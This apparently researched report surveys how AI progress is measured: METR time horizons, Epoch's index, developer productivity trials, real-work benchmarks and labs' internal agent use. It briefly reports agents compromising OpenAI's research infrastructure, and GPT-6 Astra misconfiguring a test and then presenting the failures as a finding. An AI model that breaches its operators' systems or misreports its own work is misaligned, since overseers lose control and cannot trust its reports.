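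Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Showing that progress is accelerating requires such units, just as comparing temperature rises requires each degree Celsius to mean the same amount of extra heat. A higher score is still some evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better. The ECI is linear by assumption, so a steady rise of 14 points a year could be consistent with either accelerating or slowing progress in the things people care about.

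### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

Lewis's objection may still apply to the time horizon, even though an hour is a fixed unit. METR's chart shows a rise from 3 minutes to 30 and one from 30 minutes to 5 hours as equal steps, because both are tenfold increases. They are equal gains in capability only if task difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, much as exam designers do, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier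 than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This matters for the fastest of METR's growth estimates. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. The leading models crossed most of the flat region in those months, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 probably represents a smaller gain in ability than the same proportional increase in horizon would elsewhere on the scale.

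To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some groups of tasks and predicted results on the others. It beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they used. The gains came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's published ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

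Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. Besides the horizons, it produced a general ability score for each model without converting ability into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original horizons (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability at this kind of task, even where it converts that ability into minutes badly. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty might flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, where there isn't yet enough data to tell.

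### Human times, saturation and wide ranges

METR's estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Across all 228 tasks, 29% lacked a valid measured time. Measuring more human times is slow and expensive, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

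By early 2026 the best models could also do most of the long tasks. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be over eight hours long. Cotra, who works at METR, noted in March that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, and the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks. The ranges below show the effect.

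| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

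The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR needed the harder tasks in the November update to measure later models.

Even the measured human times are uncertain, but METR treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, accounts for both problems. Including uncertainty about human times widened the ranges for the models' horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up or got a task wrong would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically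 differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is 2.3 times too short, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. At the current rate, an error of that size equals about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

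An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured growth rate more. Suppose METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 27-hour ones. The rise since March 2025 would then be 3.75 doublings instead of 4.75, and the doubling time over those 20 months would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. That would make the times for those tasks too short and the true growth faster than reported. Estimated times on long tasks could be wrong in either direction.

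The harness, the software that runs the tests, also affects the results, though less. In January 2026, METR changed its harness and reran five models on the old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness, but every new estimate stayed within the earlier range.

The evidence for rapid exponential growth on these tasks is therefore better than the evidence for any particular model's horizon. A 20% longer horizon is a poor reason to prefer one model to another.

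### What a time horizon does not mean

METR explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have to look up less.

METR compares models with contractors who are new to the project, as a freelancer or new employee would be, and who start each task with only the written instructions. METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert who already knows the code, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Most jobs also involve a lot of work with other people, and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running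 automatic tests.

Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. In follow-up research, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons grew similarly fast in several fields. For some tasks, such as understanding videos, the time a person needs was a poor predictor of whether a model succeeds, so a horizon in hours may mean little there.

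Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and that models did worse on these than on coding. Some critics also extend the comparison to work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success.

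It is also unclear what very long tasks would measure. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them at the same time. Its long tasks are supposed to be like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what has already been tried. Cotra argued that large software projects can usually be divided, so few tasks that must be done in sequence may take a year. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which wouldn't grow just because a project has many separate parts.

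### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 is a small test of how well these trends predict. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. If the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, the longest horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up and chose 24 hours as her median. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

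Within weeks the forecast looked too low. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then revised this to about 12 hours by early March after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. That was already half of Cotra's median for December. On 5 March she wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours on the sorts of tasks in METR's set, but she doubted that METR could make enough new tasks to measure it.

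METR did make new tasks, and the 27 hours it reported in November is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her revised one. If the two sets of tasks gave comparable results, the January forecast would look very good and the revision would look like an overreaction to one noisy estimate. But they may well not be comparable. Projecting back from 27 hours with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives only about 4 to 6 hours for the best model of February 2026, depending on when the 27-hour model came out. The old tasks gave about 12 hours. Either the new tasks produce shorter horizons for the same model, or Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. The last is possible because the estimate's range was 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra herself said she didn't take the number literally.

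The November figure also covers only publicly available models, and the year isn't over, so it can't show whether the best models would have passed 100 hours on tasks like the old ones. It does show how much a forecast can depend on the starting point and the choice of trend. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the original seven-month trend (a doubling time of 196 days) gives about 38 hours at the end of December, while a doubling time of 89 days gives about 156 hours.

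## How the same models do on real work

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index rely mostly on tasks that a program can score. A few groups have instead given models, or people using them, work that was not designed for automatic scoring. These studies cost more per task, cover fewer tasks, and tend to show lower ability, though how much lower varies widely.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

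Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

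1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
4. The developer reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

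The 246 tasks took an average of two hours each. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and both can rise without more work getting done, because models write longer code or because developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip. It then estimated

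*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and used the developers' forecasts to adjust for some tasks being harder than others. A negative *S* means that AI saved time.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | 20% less |
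| Measured | 19% more |

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers thought afterward that it had taken about 80. No developer did the same task both ways, so they had little to compare against. Still, an error this large is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

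A simple model shows how these causes can combine. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, and prompting the AI and checking its work takes *r* minutes. The result is usable with probability *p*; otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The expected time with AI is *r* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so AI saves time only if *r* is less than *pT*. If *p* is 40% and *r* is 45 minutes, a newcomer who needs three hours by hand will average 153 minutes with AI, which is 15% faster. An expert who needs one hour by hand will average 81 minutes, which is 35% longer. The trial allowed the expert to avoid this loss by working without AI, but the expert would have to judge in advance that AI wouldn't help.

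METR's time horizons also make the slowdown less surprising. Even people who knew the code well took two hours on average to do the trial's tasks. That is about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon, so the model would probably have failed most of the tasks by itself.

The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on an easier task, in which programmers using the same kind of AI tool built a very basic web server 56% faster. That task was self-contained, and participants could see the tests their program had to pass. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows most programmers down, and they noted that later models might well speed up the exact kind of work they had studied.

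### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR published the raw estimates but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Tools | Measured effect on time | Confidence interval |
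|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who came back | late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new ones | late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would be randomly barred from using AI on about half of their tasks. Others took part but withheld certain tasks, as 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had done. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

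To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, five take 30 minutes and five still take 60, so the average is 45 minutes and AI saves 25% of the time. But if the developer holds back four of the five faster tasks from the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, six tasks remain. With AI, one of these takes 30 minutes and five take 60, for an average of 55, so the measured saving would be only 8%.

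METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI. Developers left some tasks unfinished, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

Agents made it harder to measure how long a task took. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while the developer works on something else, and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task could be recorded as 10 minutes of the developer's time or 50 minutes in total. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

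METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further and describes "material acceleration" from newer models. That is plausible, because the missing tasks make the measured speedup too low, but the raw numbers don't establish it, since both of the newer confidence intervals include zero effect. It is also slightly odd that the newcomers had a smaller estimated gain than the returning developers, since the newcomers' projects included smaller and newer ones, where one would expect AI to help more.

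METR is considering alternatives such as short, intensive experiments with higher pay and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task. It could also randomly assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. Each option has a drawback. Assigning developers, for example, would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit for random assignment, but those who dislike working without AI for half a month would dislike a whole month more. The trial data also stop at the tools of late 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so METR has no good randomized estimate of how current agents affect experienced developers' work.

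### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR's first trial timed each task until a reviewer was satisfied. SWE-bench scores a model's bug fix by running the project's tests, without a reviewer. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a March 2026 note, METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review fixes that agents had written for three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

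Their reasons fell into three groups. Some fixes passed the tests but didn't properly solve the problem the user had reported. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were poorly written by the project's standards, which matters to the people who have to maintain the code.

If maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass the benchmark, an agent that scores 80% on it produces acceptable fixes for about 40% of its tasks. METR also showed the maintainers human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected some of these too, so METR adjusted its result for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are.

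The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one attempt. A human contributor whose fix is rejected revises it using the reviewer's comments, and an agent could do the same. Agents may also do better if told to keep changes small and follow the project's conventions, as OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do for FrontierCode. The finding is therefore a better guide to how SWE-bench scores exaggerate than to what an agent could get accepted with a reviewer's help.

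### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its employees do. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI a set of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the exercise in October to cover more of the organization's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The expanded exercise used 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October.

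For each task, Epoch's staff wrote a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague's work. A model's score is the share of the rubric that its output satisfies, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to it. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index.

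A score of 65% doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. Partial credit translates badly into finished work for the same reason that small error rates ruin long chains of reasoning. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a model satisfies each with the same probability, independently of the rest:

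| Chance per item | Chance of satisfying all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real rubric items aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that a model can improve a lot while finishing almost none of its tasks, and then fairly quickly start finishing most of them.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher would be expected to notice, without being told, that the setup was at fault. On another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still made a chart too crowded to read, whereas an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The models could suggest promising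 research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 became good enough at one basic kind of chart that Epoch dropped the task from the test and now automates part of that step in its daily work.

This is a small test from a single organization, whose employees wrote the standards for jobs they do themselves. They may be stricter with a machine than with a new colleague. A score out of 100 also doesn't show how long the remaining work takes. A 65% draft might still save most of an afternoon if an employee can fix it in 20 minutes, but it might save nothing if the fault is in the design of the experiment.

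### Research judgment

METR has been looking for similar weaknesses when models do AI research, because a company that wants to automate research needs models that can choose what to work on. In a pre-release test in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

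In one judgment task in the November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people do.

The argument task is probably the one METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's task drew on a dataset of arguments that people had already rated. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, but the ratings give researchers something to compare a model's judgments with. The test is limited, though, because a model that disagrees with the raters loses points even if it is right.

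METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The most likely explanation is that a design can meet METR's bar and still not be worth a researcher's time to build. In that case, the models have become much more competent at designing evaluations without producing more useful ones. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

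On coding and optimization tasks the picture is quite different. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Likewise, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It relied mainly on the model's strong result in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where the score is simply a measured time, and on information from Anthropic. (Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on them.)

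### From half the jobs to one in forty

Two broader tests of paid work came out within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2025, with very different results. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, supplied instructions and reference files, and produced a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation for each task. Other professionals in the same field then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's nearly 48% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

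The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had completed for pay. Human graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues compares Epoch's 65% with the index's first results, in which the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed.

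These figures date from October 2025 and don't cover any model from 2026, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. But both tests included GPT-5, which tied or won 38.8% of the time on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference must come mostly from the tests.

Part of the difference comes from the size and type of the jobs. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average and produces an ordinary office document. The freelance projects average nearly 30 hours, and many require animation, architectural models, audio or video, which language models handle badly. The files for these projects also have to open and fit together.

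Scoring also affects the results. GDPval compares two pieces of work to see which is better, so a human version with a careless mistake can lose to a neat AI version with a different mistake. The Remote Labor Index tests whether the work is acceptable, so one serious fault is enough to fail. GDPval also supplies most of the context in its instructions, while at work, finding out what the customer wants and which files matter is often a large part of the job.

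Neither percentage measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. Even if a model's memos beat a lawyer's in four out of five comparisons, the lawyer still has to talk to clients and is responsible for the advice.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark on 1 November 2026. Kan and colleagues argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. GDPx instead has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they think the strongest models will matter most, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. They worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to make the tasks realistic, and made them very hard.

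| Model | GDPx score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| Opus 5.5 (best at launch) | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% |

Scores are low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted a test that would still separate future models, so 19.3% doesn't mean that Astra can do a fifth of professional work. The legal and finance tasks give no partial credit by default. Safety filters also block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the scores of Astra and Fable. Customers in those fields would run into the same filters, so the refusals should count in a measure of how useful the models are, but not in a measure of how able they are.

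### What makes this work harder, and how fast the scores are rising

The models keep failing for the same few reasons. One is that much of what makes work acceptable isn't in the request. Nobody told GPT-6 Astra that a run with no answer should raise suspicion, and the developers in METR's trial knew things about their code that the models could not have read anywhere. People can sometimes write this context down, as Jarred Sumner did in the guide he prepared before the Bun rewrite, but doing so takes their time. Another reason is that tests don't measure every aspect of quality. More context alone would not turn a working but clumsy fix into one a maintainer wants to keep.

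Benchmarks leave most of this out because, as Naam points out, tests that must be scored automatically favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science. He estimates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as Google's internal figure at 80% success, and he found a similar gap for OpenAI. He considers the objection that some of the tasks employees give models may be impossible. That is a fair objection to tests on live work generally, since few of them measure how often a person would have succeeded.

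Real-work tests can understate what models can do, whereas benchmarks can overstate it. Most of these tests give the model one attempt, while a new employee can ask questions, look at last year's version of the work and get comments on a first draft. A company that set up its files and instructions for agents might also get better results from the same model.

Results on this kind of work are improving, in some cases quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on GDPx is about 60% higher than the best score when the benchmark launched less than four weeks earlier. On GDPval, models' scores rose from about half to over four-fifths in roughly six months. On Epoch's tasks, models failed completely in February and scored 65% on the rubric in October, though the October set was different and larger. METR's trials first showed a slowdown and now suggest a modest speed-up. These measures share no common unit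 like the time horizon, so nobody can say whether performance on messy work is doubling every four months or every twelve.

It will be hard to tell from Epoch's staff test whether progress on such work is speeding up as it has in mathematics and programming, because Epoch removes a task once a model can do it. The average score covers only the remaining tasks, so it could stay well below 100% for years while Epoch hands over more and more of the work to models.

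## AI companies as their own heaviest users

Companies that build the leading models face fewer obstacles to using them than other organizations. Their staff get new models before customers do, know how the models tend to fail, and do a lot of programming, which suits agents well. The companies can also give agents access to internal files and computers without negotiating with a supplier. If heavy use of AI can already speed up a whole line of work, the effect should appear at these companies first.

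OpenAI's staff use agents much more than its customers do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while use outside the company was lower and more uneven. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

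In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

### Spending on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how its research staff use agents. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed on 18 November. The October figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The dollar amounts are what an outside developer would pay at list prices.

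| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use by the median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000 at list price, though OpenAI presumably pays much less to run its own models. The rise partly reflects a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. Use is also uneven, with the 90th percentile at about ten times the median.

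These figures measure the inputs to research, and the early evidence on its outputs is harder to interpret. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then. Researchers asked for less technical help in one of the main support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote.

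OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. That is a strong endorsement, but the question was hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's estimates of success come closer to measuring results. For the September report, an AI classifier sorted researchers' tasks by how long a person would need and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could establish the outcome. It updated the method for the November report, which gives these rates of success without human intervention:

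| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the average success rate without any improvement in the models. If researchers assigned only those two kinds of work, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 30% to 60% would raise the average from 41% to 57%, even with agents no better at either job. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this bias, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The average can also understate improvement, since researchers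 who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could matter too, because research often produces results that are hard to judge, and agents may do worse on such tasks than on the ones OpenAI could score.

But agents also help with many tasks they can't finish alone. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This helps explain OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. With a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, such a system still needs a good deal of supervision.

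Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the models in coming up with ideas.

### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

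Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the measure as one of three that AI companies could publish. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and organized them into 542 categories, some nested inside others.
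2. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated the tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself).

The index weights tasks by the human working time they take. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

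By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

The 26% figure is less dramatic than it may sound, because a task counts toward it only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks across that line at about the same time. Claude also rated Anthropic's use of Claude, and it may misjudge how much people contributed in unrecorded conversations. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work, whereas OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers choose to give them.

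### Why much more code need not mean much faster research

Computer scientists use a formula named after the engineer Gene Amdahl to work out how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A research project might need 60 days of coding and 40 days of other work, such as choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 6 days, but the other work still takes 40. The project then takes 46 days instead of 100, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

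| Share of work that speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further achieves little. The other work still takes 40 days, which is now 87% of the project, so the company gains more by speeding up that work.

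The formula assumes that each project needs as much code as before, which means that people who finish 2.2 times as many projects write 2.2 times as much code. Anthropic's increase in code is far larger, so its staff must be writing more code per project. The extra code might be valuable, for example if it lets them run experiments they once had to skip, or it might be worth very little.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate its value from an earlier Anthropic figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that nothing else had become faster. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by the square root of the increase in code:

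8^0.5 = 2.83

Unlike Amdahl's formula, this model lets more code make up for some of the other work, though each extra line adds less than the last. When Kwa varied how well code can substitute for other work, the result mostly stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. It fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The gain is smaller if AI also uses more lines to do the same thing. Data from METR's first trial suggested that developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

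If a company's researchers each get 2.83 times as much done, the company as a whole speeds up by less than that, because AI research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labor to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With no extra computing power, the company would move about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

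The same square-root rule gives an implausible 6.7-fold gain for the 45-fold increase reported in Anthropic's October filing. The two code figures count different people and periods, but the result suggests that lines of code have become a poor guide to research output. The pattern is similar for software outside the AI companies. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites an analysis by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

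### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to look at whether the company's models are improving faster than before, instead of looking at its code. This is also difficult, as METR (2026) pointed out in July, because it requires working out how much of the improvement is due to AI.

METR attempted both steps in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examine internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

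The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
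| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

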